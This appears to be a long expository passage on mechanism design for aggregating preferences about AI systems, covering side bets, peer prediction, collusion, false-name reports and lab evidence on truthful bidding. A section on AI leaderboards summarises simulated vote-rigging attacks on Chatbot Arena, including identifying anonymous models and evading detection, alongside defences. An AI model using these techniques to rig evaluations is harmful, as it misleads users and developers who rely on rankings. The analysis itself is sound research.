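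Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, applied the idea to a seller who wants to earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value. Suppose two bidders each value an object at 10 or 20, with equal probability, and their values match with probability 0.6. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 20 gains 10 when the other's value is 10, for an average gain of 4. A bidder with a value of 10 gains nothing. The seller earns 13 on average, although the higher value averages 17.

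Now the seller adds an entry bet. Each bidder receives 8 if the other bids 10 and pays 12 if the other bids 20. On average, the bet costs a low-value bidder nothing and a high-value bidder 4, which is that bidder's entire average gain, so the seller earns 17 on average. The bet doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid, so bidding one's true value is still a dominant strategy. It changes each bidder's payment only by an amount that bidder can't influence, as payment equivalence requires. But revenue equivalence fails. The same bidder wins with or without the bet, and low-value bidders gain nothing on average either way, yet the seller earns 4 more on average with the bet.

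Such bets can single out each type only if no type's beliefs are an average of other types' beliefs. Suppose cautious people think 60% of others are cautious, permissive people think 40% are, and moderates think 50% are. If cautious and permissive people both expect to lose 1 on a bet about whether another person is cautious, moderates also expect to lose 1, so the developer can't offer moderates a fair bet that both other types would avoid.

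### Why the bets are impractical

*Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) reports that Crémer himself would not use one of these auctions to sell a good, and that he thought the puzzle was to understand why. The usual explanation is that weak correlation requires enormous payments. Crémer found this insufficient because ordinary auctions are common even where correlation is high.

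Risk aversion is part of the answer. A person with wealth 30 and square-root utility would pay only about 0.05 to avoid a bet of +2 or −3, but about 6.9 to avoid a bet of +24.5 or −25.5. Honest people would need about that much compensation to take the larger bet, for a deterrent worth only 1. Budgets set a harder limit. If a person can lose at most 20, the largest deterrent that a fair bet can provide is 6.7 when the matching probability is 0.6, and 0.78 when it is 0.51. Amarante credits Jacques Robert with the formal result, published in 1991, that full extraction fails if bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount.

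The Dughmi-Peres insurance can't fix these bets, because it replaces an uncertain payoff with its average for a person of the reported type. The bets are fair for an honest person, so that average is zero, and a liar would lose nothing either.

The bets also depend on accurate beliefs. Suppose the developer sets the stakes for a matching probability of 0.51 but people believe it is 0.49. They then lose 1 on average by reporting honestly and nothing by lying, so an error of two percentage points reverses the incentive.

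*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) studies a designer who knows only a range of beliefs that each type might hold. The designer can still extract the full surplus if the ranges are narrow, but not if they are wide. In the example, suppose people may put the probability of a match anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. If a bet pays 4.5 on a match and loses 5.5 otherwise, then on average an honest person never loses money and a liar always loses at least 1. If the range reaches down to 0.5, a cautious and a permissive person may hold the same beliefs about others, and the designer cannot use any bet to tell them apart. Lopomo and colleagues find that when beliefs overlap enough, the designer can do no better than offer everyone the same contract.

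Two groups may also have the same beliefs but different valuations. A hospital and a law firm that have read the same survey may both expect 60% of other groups to want more caution, even though caution is worth 60 to one and 30 to the other. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue that full extraction is the exception once such cases are possible. Later work cited by Lopomo and colleagues uses a different mathematical definition of what is typical and reaches the opposite conclusion.

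*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) finds that a limited number of past samples can be enough for a seller who doesn't know the exact distribution, if there are only finitely many candidate distributions. Bidders must still know the distribution and be indifferent to risk.

### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction uses the same kind of bet to pay people for judgements that nobody can check. Several raters see the same item, and each rater's pay depends on how their report compares with the others'. Suppose two raters judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful, each verdict is equally common, and their honest judgements agree 60% of the time. Each rater gets a fixed wage, plus 2 if their reports match or minus 3 if they differ. Each then does best by reporting honestly, provided the other does too.

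Paying raters the same amount for any agreement can encourage them to lie when one verdict is rare. Suppose raters see harm in 30% of responses, and a rater who sees harm expects another rater to see it only 40% of the time. If any match pays 1, she earns 0.4 on average by reporting harm and 0.6 by reporting no harm. If a match on "harmful" pays 2 and a match on "harmless" pays 1, she earns 0.8 by reporting harm, so honesty pays more. A rater who sees no harm also earns more by being honest, 0.74 compared with 0.51. To choose these rewards, the developer must know how often raters see harm and how often they agree. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi et al., 2025) says that most existing mechanisms assume this kind of prior knowledge, and calls the assumption unrealistic.

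A more awkward problem is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If all raters call every response harmless without reading it, they always match and earn 2 each time under the first bet, while honest raters average zero. No rater gains by being the only one to read the responses, so this is also an equilibrium. It takes less work than honest rating, and the developer learns nothing from the ratings.

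Comparing reports across different items removes the incentive for raters to always give the same label. The developer pays 1 if two raters agree about the same response and deducts 1 if their reports on two unrelated responses agree. Raters who always say "harmless" get $1-1=0$. Honest raters in the first example agree 60% of the time on the same response and 50% of the time on unrelated ones, so they average 0.1. Han and colleagues cite a mechanism by Shnayder and co-authors in which no equilibrium pays more than the honest one. But raters who all swap the two labels agree as often as honest raters, so they earn the same, and no mechanism can prevent this without prior knowledge.

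Han and colleagues instead let the developer learn how raters' judgements are related during the work. Their mechanism pays generously at first, so that honesty is best even if the developer's estimates are wrong, and reduces the payments as the estimates improve. Over $T$ rounds, the excess cost grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the excess per round approaches zero. Their proof assumes that raters are risk-neutral and care only about the current round's pay. A company that would profit from a permissive assistant also cares about that profit, so the payments at stake would have to exceed what it gains from misreporting to keep it honest.

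### When other people hold the evidence

Suppose a developer must choose one assistant, either cautious A or permissive B, for both a patients' association and a company. The company earns 40 more from B than from A. If B gives dangerous advice, A is worth 60 more than B to the patients. If B is safe, the patients value both equally. Only the company has tested B. The best choice is A if B is dangerous and B otherwise.

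Under VCG, the company would report its valuation and its test results, and the developer would work out the patients' valuation from those results. If the company reports danger, A wins and the company gets nothing. If it reports that B is safe, B wins, and the company pays nothing because the patients appear to lose nothing. It therefore gains 40 by hiding the danger. VCG is truthful with private values because a person's report can't change the prices they face. Here the company's report changes the developer's estimate of the harm to others, which changes the company's own price.

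A different price can help if everyone knows that B is worth 40 to the company. If the developer charges exactly 40, the company is indifferent between the two assistants and has no reason to lie about its tests. But suppose only the company knows whether B is worth 30 or 40 to it. The charge for B can't depend on anything else the company says, or the company would choose the report with the lowest charge. If the company values B at 40 and has found danger, it must not want B, so the charge must be at least 40. If it values B at 30 and has found B safe, it must want B, so the charge can't exceed 30. No charge meets both conditions, and side bets can't help because the patients have no information to compare with the company's.

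The company knows both what it wants and what is true, and the payments that stop people from lying about their preferences differ from those that stop them from lying about their evidence. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, show that this conflict can arise even when each person's preference and evidence are single numbers that affect valuations in a regular way.

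### The limits of ex post honesty

Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is too strong a requirement when values are interdependent, because a person who trusts other people's reports may regret being honest if those people lied about their evidence. The usual substitute is ex post incentive compatibility, under which honesty is best whatever information the others have, as long as they report it honestly. With private values, the two conditions are the same.

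In the example, charging 35 for B would still make the decision depend on the company's private value, though the decision would not always be the best one. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that even this is generally impossible when each person's information has several dimensions and affects the others' valuations. For all but exceptional valuations, the only ex post incentive compatible rules that don't use chance choose the same option whatever anyone reports.

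To see why, suppose that two groups each have two pieces of information, written $s_1$ for group 1 and $s_2$ for group 2. Let $\Delta_i(s_1,s_2)$ be how much more group $i$ values B than A. The extra price of B for group 1 can depend only on group 2's information, so write it as $p_1(s_2)$, and likewise $p_2(s_1)$ for group 2. Where a small change in either group's report would switch the decision, both groups must be indifferent:

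$$\Delta_1(s_1,s_2)=p_1(s_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_2(s_1,s_2)=p_2(s_1).$$

Suppose group 1's two pieces of information change together so that the decision stays on this boundary. Both equations must still hold, so the rate at which one piece offsets the other must be the same in $\Delta_1$ as in $\Delta_2-p_2$. The developer can choose $p_2$ to make the rates agree for one value of $s_2$. But the rates must also agree for every nearby value, and because $p_2$ can't vary with $s_2$, this is impossible for most valuation functions.

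With private values, VCG makes the two rates agree because it charges group 2 what group 1 loses. Another exception is when each group's valuation is the sum of a part that depends on its own information and a part that depends on the other group's. The developer can then run VCG on the first parts alone. In the earlier example, this would ignore the company's evidence about the harm to patients, which made its information important to others.

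*Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions* (Hashimoto, 2008) reaches a similar result without quasi-linear utility. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) shows that private goods are an exception. The impossibility proof needs at least two people to care about every choice, but when one bidder gets an object, the losers don't care which of the others has it. Bikhchandani constructs an auction in which the winner pays what the object would have been worth to them if their information had been just good enough to win. However, the seller keeps the object when the two highest values are close. This auction could suit the sale of an advertising slot, but the behaviour of a shared assistant is not a private good, because it affects everyone who uses the assistant.

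The problem is worse without payments. In *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) consider two people choosing between a safe option worth zero and a risky one. Each person's information is a number between −1 and 1, and the risky option is worth their own number plus half of the other person's. Suppose person 1's number is −0.4 and person 2's is either 0.5 or 0.9. Person 2 prefers the risky option in both cases, since it is worth 0.3 or 0.7 to them, but person 1 prefers it only if person 2's number is 0.9. If the rule chose the risky option only at 0.9, person 2 would claim 0.9 even when their number was 0.5. The rule must therefore make the same choice in both cases, and a chain of similar comparisons shows that it must make the same choice in every case.

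The same happens if the weight of one half is replaced by any number strictly between 0 and 1. With weight 0, values are private, and with weight 1, the two people always agree. A majority vote between two options, which was truthful with private values, therefore loses its ex post guarantee if voters care even slightly about each other's evidence. Feng and colleagues note that even dictatorship fails, because a dictator might want to change her decision after learning what others know.

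Some honesty may survive if participants learn less about each other. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of a second-price auction in which each bidder's information has a private part and a part that matters to both. In equilibrium, no bidder wants to change their bid after seeing the other's bid, although some would if they saw all of the other's information. This guarantee depends on the bidders knowing how information is distributed and drawing the right conclusions from a bid.

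### The winner's curse

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's 1982 theory of auctions covers both correlated private values and interdependent ones. They assume that bidders' information is affiliated, meaning roughly that good news for one bidder makes good news for the others more likely. If bidders are alike and risk-neutral, a second-price auction then earns at least as much on average as a first-price auction, and an open auction with rising bids earns at least as much as either. In the open auction, bidders can learn from the prices at which others drop out. These rankings assume that bidders account for what they can infer from winning.

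Suppose an object is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, and each bidder has an estimate that is equally likely to lie anywhere within 12 of the true value. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of four estimates is 7.2 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 9 too high. In a second-price auction where everyone bids their estimate, the winner pays the second-highest estimate and loses 2.4 on average with four bidders and 6 with seven. Bidders can avoid this loss, known as the winner's curse, by bidding less than their estimates, and by a larger margin when there are more rivals.

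Kagel and Levin (1986) tested this in first-price auctions with estimates of the same kind. Experienced bidders made profits in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven, where they bid more aggressively. When the experimenters announced extra information about the object's value, the seller's revenue rose in auctions without a winner's curse but fell in auctions with one, because the announcement corrected bidders' overestimates.

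A developer who lets groups pay for influence could see the same pattern. Suppose ten groups estimate how much a new feature would benefit users, and the group with the highest estimate pays to have it added. That group has probably overestimated the benefit, even if it reported its estimate honestly. If the developer publishes evidence before the groups report, they have less to infer from winning. This may reduce the developer's revenue, but a developer who wants good decisions should accept that.

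### Payments that wait for evidence

Bergemann and colleagues avoid the impossibility by using information that arrives after the decision. People report their preferences and evidence, and the developer chooses the option that looks best, then sets the payments once it has data on how that option turned out.

In the example, the developer could charge the company 60 if B wins and turns out to be dangerous, and nothing otherwise. If the company values B at 40 and knows that it is dangerous, hiding the danger gains it 40 but costs it 60. If the company values B at 30 and knows that it is safe, it can say so and pay nothing. This charge meets both demands, which no fixed charge could do.

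The general rule gives each participant the value the others get from the decision, calculated from their reported preferences and the later data, plus an amount the participant can't influence. Each participant then gains most when the decision is best for everyone, so honesty is best as long as the others are honest too. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works exactly if the data reveal the truth.

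It also works exactly with noisy data if the estimate is right on average and valuations change in proportion to the quantity being estimated. Suppose a later safety review gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If B wins, the developer charges the company 80 if the review finds B dangerous and pays the company 20 if it finds B safe. The average charge is $0.8 \times 80 - 0.2 \times 20 = 60$ if B is dangerous and $0.2 \times 80 - 0.8 \times 20 = 0$ if B is safe. This is again a side bet, with a review in place of another person's report, so an honest company must be able to bear the risk of losing 80.

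If valuations are not proportional to the estimated quantity, honesty is only approximately best, and the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks about as fast as the error in the data.

The payments can also reward useful evidence. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two people choose a number, such as a level of caution. Each person's ideal level is an unknown safe level plus a personal bias, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal. Suppose the two biases differ by 4, and one person's evidence moves the best estimate of the safe level by 3. On average, that person pays $4^2/4=4$ for pulling the decision towards their preference and receives $3^2=9$ for the evidence, a net gain of 5.

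Bergemann and colleagues extend the method to language models, with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. They suggest learning what users need from clicks, follow-up questions and the time people spend on a response. These data are weak evidence about some kinds of harm, since people may spend a long time on a conversation that is bad for them.

A developer also learns only about the options it tries. Suppose a competitor who would profit from A falsely claims that B is dangerous. The developer chooses A, nobody uses B, and no data reveal the lie. Bergemann and colleagues meet the same problem in advertising auctions, where an advertisement that nobody sees gets no clicks. They suggest using data from elsewhere or occasionally showing a random advertisement, although the payments become very large if this is done rarely. A developer could release B to a small share of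 users, but only if the possible harm is limited.

The method also assumes that people care about each other's evidence but not each other's preferences. If a user values a feature more because others like it, reporting a preference changes the payments directly, and the proof fails.

In an earlier mechanism by Claudio Mezzetti, participants report after the decision how much they benefited from it, and each person's payment depends on the others' reports. This needs no outside data, but because people's own reports don't affect their payments, they have no reason either to lie or to make sure their reports are accurate.

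### Which questions are of which kind

Whether a mechanism can stay truthful depends on the question that the developer asks.

| Question | Would people change their valuation on learning what others know? | What a developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| How formal, long or humorous should replies be? | Rarely, even if tastes are strongly correlated | VCG, or a majority vote between two options |
| How many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one injury? | Little, once the risks are public | VCG, after publishing the evidence |
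| Does the assistant's advice on drug doses injure patients? | Yes, because hospitals and companies hold different records | Payments tied to later injury data |
| Would the assistant help someone build a weapon? | Yes, and the best evidence may be secret | Independent testing, because waiting for harm is unacceptable |
| Does this response break a written rule? | Yes, because raters are judging the same fact | Peer prediction, with expert checks on a sample |

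Many disputes about AI behaviour combine two of these questions. Two hospitals may disagree about refusals because they have seen different injury records, weigh injuries against delays differently, or both. A single score for each response doesn't show which. A developer who treats the scores as private values will count a mistaken belief about injuries as a preference.

Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite propose collecting participants' evidence separately from their preferences. In their mechanism, as Bergemann and colleagues describe it, participants first report their evidence, and the designer announces what it implies. Participants then report how much they value each option given this announcement, and the designer uses VCG to choose an option. The second stage has private values because everyone now has the same evidence.

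Participants can still manipulate the first stage, but the danger depends on how much any one of them knows that the rest don't. McLean and Postlewaite showed in related work that honest reporting is possible if each person's evidence adds nothing to what the others know together, and approximately possible if it adds little. A thousand doctors who see similar patients come close to this condition. But if a company alone holds the test results for its own product, a developer would need an independent test or a later charge to get an honest report from it.

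## Groups that coordinate their reports

Strategyproofness ensures only that no one can gain by lying alone. But people with similar preferences want the same decision, so they have a reason to change their reports together.

### How two groups can win for free

In the three-group example, suppose group 1 values assistant A at 500 instead of 60, while groups 2 and 3 still value B at 40 and 30. If everyone is honest, VCG picks A. Now suppose groups 2 and 3 each report 1,000 for B, so B wins by 2,000 to 500. B would still have won by 1,000 to 500 without group 2, so group 2 causes no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of group 3. Together they get a decision worth 70 to them for free, and group 1 loses 500.

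| Reports of groups 2 and 3 for B | Winner | Net gain of group 2 | Net gain of group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 30 (honest) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 and 30 | B | −430 | 30 |
| 40 and 1,000 | B | 40 | −430 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | B | 40 | 30 |

A group that exaggerates alone gets a ruinous bill. But if each group trusts the other to report 1,000, neither can gain by breaking the agreement, so they need no contract or punishment to enforce it.

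Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes the same weakness in an auction of two licences. One bidder would pay \$2 billion for the pair, and two others would pay \$0.5 billion each for a single licence. The two small bidders should lose, but if each bids \$2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing.

Other payment rules don't solve the problem. Because of payment equivalence, any truthful mechanism that maximises total value must charge group 3 more for B than for A, by the amount of harm B does to the other groups. This harm is group 1's value for A minus group 2's value for B, so it falls by one unit for every unit group 2 adds to its reported value for B. Group 2's report must therefore affect what group 3 pays when B wins, what it pays when A wins, or both. When the decision isn't close, group 2 can lower group 3's payment without changing the decision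 or its own payment, and group 3 can do the same for group 2. Every truthful mechanism that always maximises total value is therefore open to collusion, even if only one pair of groups can collude.

Truthful prices can even make collusion easier. Marshall and Marx, in *Bidder Collusion* (2006), show that a ring whose members can't control each other's bids can end all competition among themselves in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. Suppose two ring members value an object at 100 and 90, and an outsider values it at 40. In a second-price auction, the weaker member stays out and the stronger one bids 100 and pays 40. The weaker member has no reason to cheat, because outbidding its partner would mean paying 100, more than its own value. In a first-price auction, the stronger member would have to bid just above 40 to benefit from the deal, and the weaker one could then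 bid 45 and take the object.

### Rules that resist coalitions

A majority vote between two options resists coalitions as long as nobody pays for votes. The losing side is already voting for its option, so it needs help from someone who prefers the other one.

Hervé Moulin's 1980 work on median rules extends this to a single scale. Suppose five users' ideal levels of caution are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, so the median is 5. The users at 2 and 3 would like less caution, but their reports are already below the median, so lowering them doesn't change it. To bring the median down, they need one of the other three to report a number below 5, and all three would be worse off if it fell.

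This protection disappears when a decision has several dimensions, because people can trade support. Suppose three labellers give the following weights to three features, each of which the developer can set anywhere from 0 to 1:

| | Caution | Humour | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Labeller 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Labeller 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The median weight for every feature is −1, so the developer sets all three to 0 and everyone gets 0 points. No labeller can gain by lying on their own. But labellers 1 and 2 can agree to each claim a weight of 1 for the other's favourite feature. The medians for caution and humour then rise to 1, so the developer sets both features to 1. Labellers 1 and 2 get $3-1=2$ points each, and labeller 3 gets −2.

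This example satisfies the box assumption behind the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. They note that having many features can make a median rule manipulable. Their guarantee assumes the other labellers' data stays fixed, so it doesn't cover trades like this one.

The trade raises total satisfaction from 0 to 2, because the median did not reflect how strongly each labeller felt about one feature. If the favourites had weights of 1.5 instead of 3, labellers 1 and 2 would still gain 0.5 each, but the total would fall to −1. Coordination can also improve the outcome of a random ballot. Suppose two users each value their favourite assistant at 1, a shared second choice at 0.9 and the other's favourite at zero. Honest ballots give each of them 0.5 on average, but if both name the second choice, each gets 0.9.

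Trades under the median rule are harder to sustain than the agreement under VCG. Once labeller 2 has supported caution, labeller 1 does better by reporting honestly on humour, which gives labeller 1 a total of 3 and labeller 2 a total of −1. If reports are secret, labeller 2 can't check whether labeller 1 kept the promise.

### One participant posing as several

Someone who controls several accounts can coordinate reports without having to trust anyone else. A group that values B at 70 could register as two groups and report 1,000 from each, with the same result as above. In 2004, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no auction of several different items can both remove the incentive to submit such false-name bids and always allocate the items efficiently.

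Sun and colleagues make it a dominant strategy for each group to report its true size, but their proof assumes a fixed list of groups. In the earlier example with responses X and Y, group 1 had one member and a net gain of 69.0 from honesty. If it claims 20 members, the trained model gives X almost every time. That model is worth 100 to group 1, but the fee rises to 65.7, so its net gain falls to 34.3. If group 1 instead registers as two groups of ten, it gets practically the same model for a total fee of about 0.01. Neither invented group owes much, because each would have won without the other.

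Checking membership lists would stop groups from inventing members, but not from splitting. Suppose group 1 really has two members and group 2 has one. As a single group, group 1 pays 23.1. If its members register separately and report honestly, the trained model is the same, but they pay only 11.1 in total. The total falls because the fee rises roughly with the square of a participant's influence when that influence is small, so two halves together pay about half as much as the whole. The developer can't just charge people who give similar reports as one group, because independent people may agree.

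Quadratic funding, a way of subsidising public projects that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, has a similar weakness. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a matching fund pays the difference. A single donation of 100 attracts no match. If the donor splits it equally among 100 accounts, the project receives $100^2 = 10{,}000$, of which the fund pays 9,900. A hundred real donors who agree to support each other's projects can exploit the same formula. Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding for open-source software, responded to fake accounts and coordinated donations by screening identities and reducing the match for people who repeatedly fund the same projects.

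The organiser of a mechanism may use false names too. Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills, who bid on a seller's behalf to raise the price. An AI developer that collects VCG fees could do the same. If it added an invented fourth group that values A at 9 to the original three-group example, B would still win, but the total fees of groups 2 and 3 would rise from 50 to 68. Participants would need an independent audit of the list of groups to rule this out.

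### Vote manipulation on AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards offer evidence on how many coordinated reports it takes to change a result. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as developers fit reward models in RLHF. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so companies have a motive to cheat.

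In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million votes. They found that an attacker can recognise a chosen model's anonymous responses about 95% of the time and vote for them. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 such votes. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker had to go through about 45,000 comparisons to cast them.

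An attacker can also promote a model by voting in comparisons that don't include it, because every vote shifts the scores of its rivals. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested a method that uses these comparisons too. With 20,000 new votes and known model identities, it raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for voting only in comparisons that included the promoted model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace the effect to the same weakness of the Borda count that affects preference training.

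Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the smallest set of changes that would produce a new leader. In a set of 57,477 votes, reversing three was enough. This shows how narrow the lead was, but a real attacker can't choose which old votes to reverse.

| Study | Votes in the data | Change in ranking | Votes needed |
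|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 2nd to 1st | 696 |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 5th to 1st | 3,127 |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 129th to 125th | 381 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Up 2 or 3 places | Under 2,000 for many models |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | New leader | 3 reversed or 9 added |

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows only roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of them would be more than 100,000.

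Reporting uncertainty also helps. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing a single vote was enough to swap two neighbouring models in the middle of the same ranking, but it took 12 reversed votes to put the lower model ahead with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. A developer who changes a model's behaviour only when the difference in support is statistically clear would likewise gain some protection, though not much against an organised group.

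Some attackers may manipulate the list of options instead of the votes. Fleisig and colleagues show that adding ten copies of a well-chosen third model can raise a favoured model by up to 15 places. The copies lose to the favoured model but beat its rivals, which lowers the rivals' scores. Giving less weight to wins by weak models reduced the largest possible gain to 8 places but slightly increased the average gain.

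### Defences and their limits

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about \$440 if a site had no defences, mostly for learning to recognise the model. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, including bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. Requiring logins makes each account costly, and with vote limits an attacker needs more accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, each comparison would cost the attacker about \$2.20, or \$99,000 for the 45,000 comparisons in the example above.

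Looking for suspicious voters is less reliable. A statistical test caught simulated attackers who voted at random on models they didn't care about, but not those who followed the public ranking there. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking exposes these attackers, but makes the ranking less accurate for everyone who uses it. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the historical pattern, but even with the strictest filter, the attacks on all comparisons raised a model by six or seven places. In preference training, such a filter would also discard honest reports from people with unusual views.

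All these attacks were simulations, so they show what is possible rather than how often people cheat. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. But the detection results suggest that a careful attempt could go unnoticed.

### Are coalitions too hard to hold together?

A defender of truthful mechanisms can reply that conspirators must find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. The reply is good when a mechanism rewards conspirators for breaking the agreement, as the median rule does, and nobody can verify how others reported. Fleisig and colleagues rely on a similar argument when they suggest verified logins, which would force an attacker to recruit many real voters.

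That reply is weak when a few organisations take part repeatedly. Rings of two or three bidders have operated in auctions of antiques, fish, timber and wool. Some bidders have coordinated without an explicit agreement. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz reported in 2000 that firms in US spectrum auctions signalled to each other through their bids, kept prices low, and punished uncooperative rivals by bidding against them elsewhere. The departments and hospitals that Sun and colleagues have in mind would also know each other and might take part together again whenever the provider retrains the model.

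Large anonymous groups are safer only if the mechanism limits what each person can report. Without a limit, two users could outbid a million others under VCG and pay nothing. Suppose instead that a million users score two assistants, A and B, with scores limited to between 0 and 1, and A's total is 10,000 higher. If 12,000 users (1.2%) who prefer B by only 0.1 all report a difference of 1, B wins by 800. None of them changes the result alone, so VCG charges them nothing. They don't need secrecy or trust, because exaggerating costs each of them almost nothing even if the others don't join in. A popular social media account could organise them with one public message.

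A developer can make this harder by inviting a random sample of verified people instead of holding an open vote. In an open vote, a coalition's members can all turn out while most other users stay away, but in a random sample the coalition's share is roughly the same as its share of the population. Any of the 12,000 who are sampled can still exaggerate, but they won't make up half of the voters.

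## Whether people tell the truth when it is their best strategy

Even if people can pay, act alone and know what each option is worth to them, so that honesty is their best strategy, the developer learns their preferences only if they follow that strategy. Economists can test whether people do in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the values. If an experimenter promises to pay a bidder \$12 for an object, it is worth \$12 to her, and any other bid in a second-price auction is a misreport.

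### Overbidding and slow learning

In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported that people in second-price auctions usually bid more than their values. When Kagel and Levin ran further auctions in 1993, 27% of bids were truthful and 67% were too high. In an open auction with a rising price, where theory predicts the same result, bidders learn almost at once to drop out when the price reaches their value.

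In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023), 46 people each bid in ten auctions, with two bidders per auction. Values were random whole numbers from 0 to 100 tokens, 20 tokens were worth £1, and participants earned about £19.60 on average. Only 18% of bids equalled the bidder's value (28% were within one token of it), and 39% were too high. Practice didn't help, as bids were an estimated 1.01 times the value over all ten rounds and about 1.10 times in the last five.

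Bidders learn slowly to bid honestly because overbidding loses them little. Suppose a bidder with a value of 60 bids 70 against an honest rival. If the rival's value is below 60, she wins at the same price as with an honest bid. If it is above 70, she loses either way. She overpays only in the remaining 10% of auctions, by 5 tokens on average. The mistake costs her an average of half a token per auction, or 2.5 pence, and she still profits from six out of seven wins. A group that reports a reward model to Sun and colleagues' mechanism would learn even less from experience, because it would see one model and one fee, but not what a different report would have produced.

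Most of these experiments use cash prizes, but stakeholders in an AI system care about things with no fixed cash value. In *A novel experimental test of truthful bidding in second-price auctions* (Rosato and Tymula, 2024), 78 people in Sydney each received 25 Australian dollars and bid for two items, a voucher worth a random amount of up to \$20 in cash and a travel mug that sold for \$22.95. To find out how much each person valued the mug, the experimenters then had them choose between buying it at a fixed price and receiving various sums of money. Suppose one person bid \$12 and her rival bid \$8. If her bid was honest, winning the mug for \$8 would gain her \$4. If she later preferred buying the mug for \$8 to receiving \$5, it was worth more than \$13 to her, so her bid was too low.

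By this test, 13% of people bid honestly for the mug, compared with 40% for the voucher. The table also includes figures that Rosato and Tymula give for their own earlier experiment (2019) and for experiments by Cooper and Fang (2008) and Garratt and co-authors (2012).

| Experiment | Honest | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, 1993 | 27% | 6% | 67% |
| Cooper and Fang, 2008 | 44% | 16% | 40% |
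| Garratt and co-authors, 2012 | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| Rosato and Tymula, 2019 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Dianat and Freer | 18% | 42% | 39% |
| Rosato and Tymula, voucher | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Rosato and Tymula, mug | 13% | 50% | 37% |

The figure for the mug depends on treating the later choices as people's true preferences. Rosato and Tymula acknowledge that the bids could be right and the choices distorted. Either way, the two methods gave inconsistent values for the same mug. People who overbid for the voucher were as likely to underbid for the mug as to overbid for it. A developer therefore couldn't use a practice auction to measure each person's bias and correct for it later.

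### Public decisions with VCG payments

The laboratory experiments closest to choosing an AI system together test the pivotal mechanism, which is VCG with the charges described at the start. In these experiments, a group usually uses the mechanism to decide whether to carry out a public project, a choice with the same form as the one between assistants A and B.

Fewer than half of the reports were honest in two experiments on the pivotal mechanism, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac's *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (2000) and Kawagoe and Mori's *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?* (2001). Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac found that misreporting was much more costly than they had expected, and they couldn't say why. They concluded that the mechanism didn't deserve further practical consideration.

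Kawagoe and Mori point out that, in any particular case, some lies do as well as the truth. In the first example, group 2 paid 30 for assistant B whether it reported 31, 40 or 4,000. It would have had to compare many possible cases to see that 40 is the only report that is never worse than any other.

The mechanism also has many equilibria, and some lead to the wrong decision. Suppose group 1, which values A at 60, reports 200, while groups 2 and 3, which value B at 40 and 30, both report zero. A wins, although B is worth more in total. Group 2 or group 3 could change the result alone only by paying 200, far more than B is worth to either of them. No group can gain by changing only its own report, so the wrong decision can persist.

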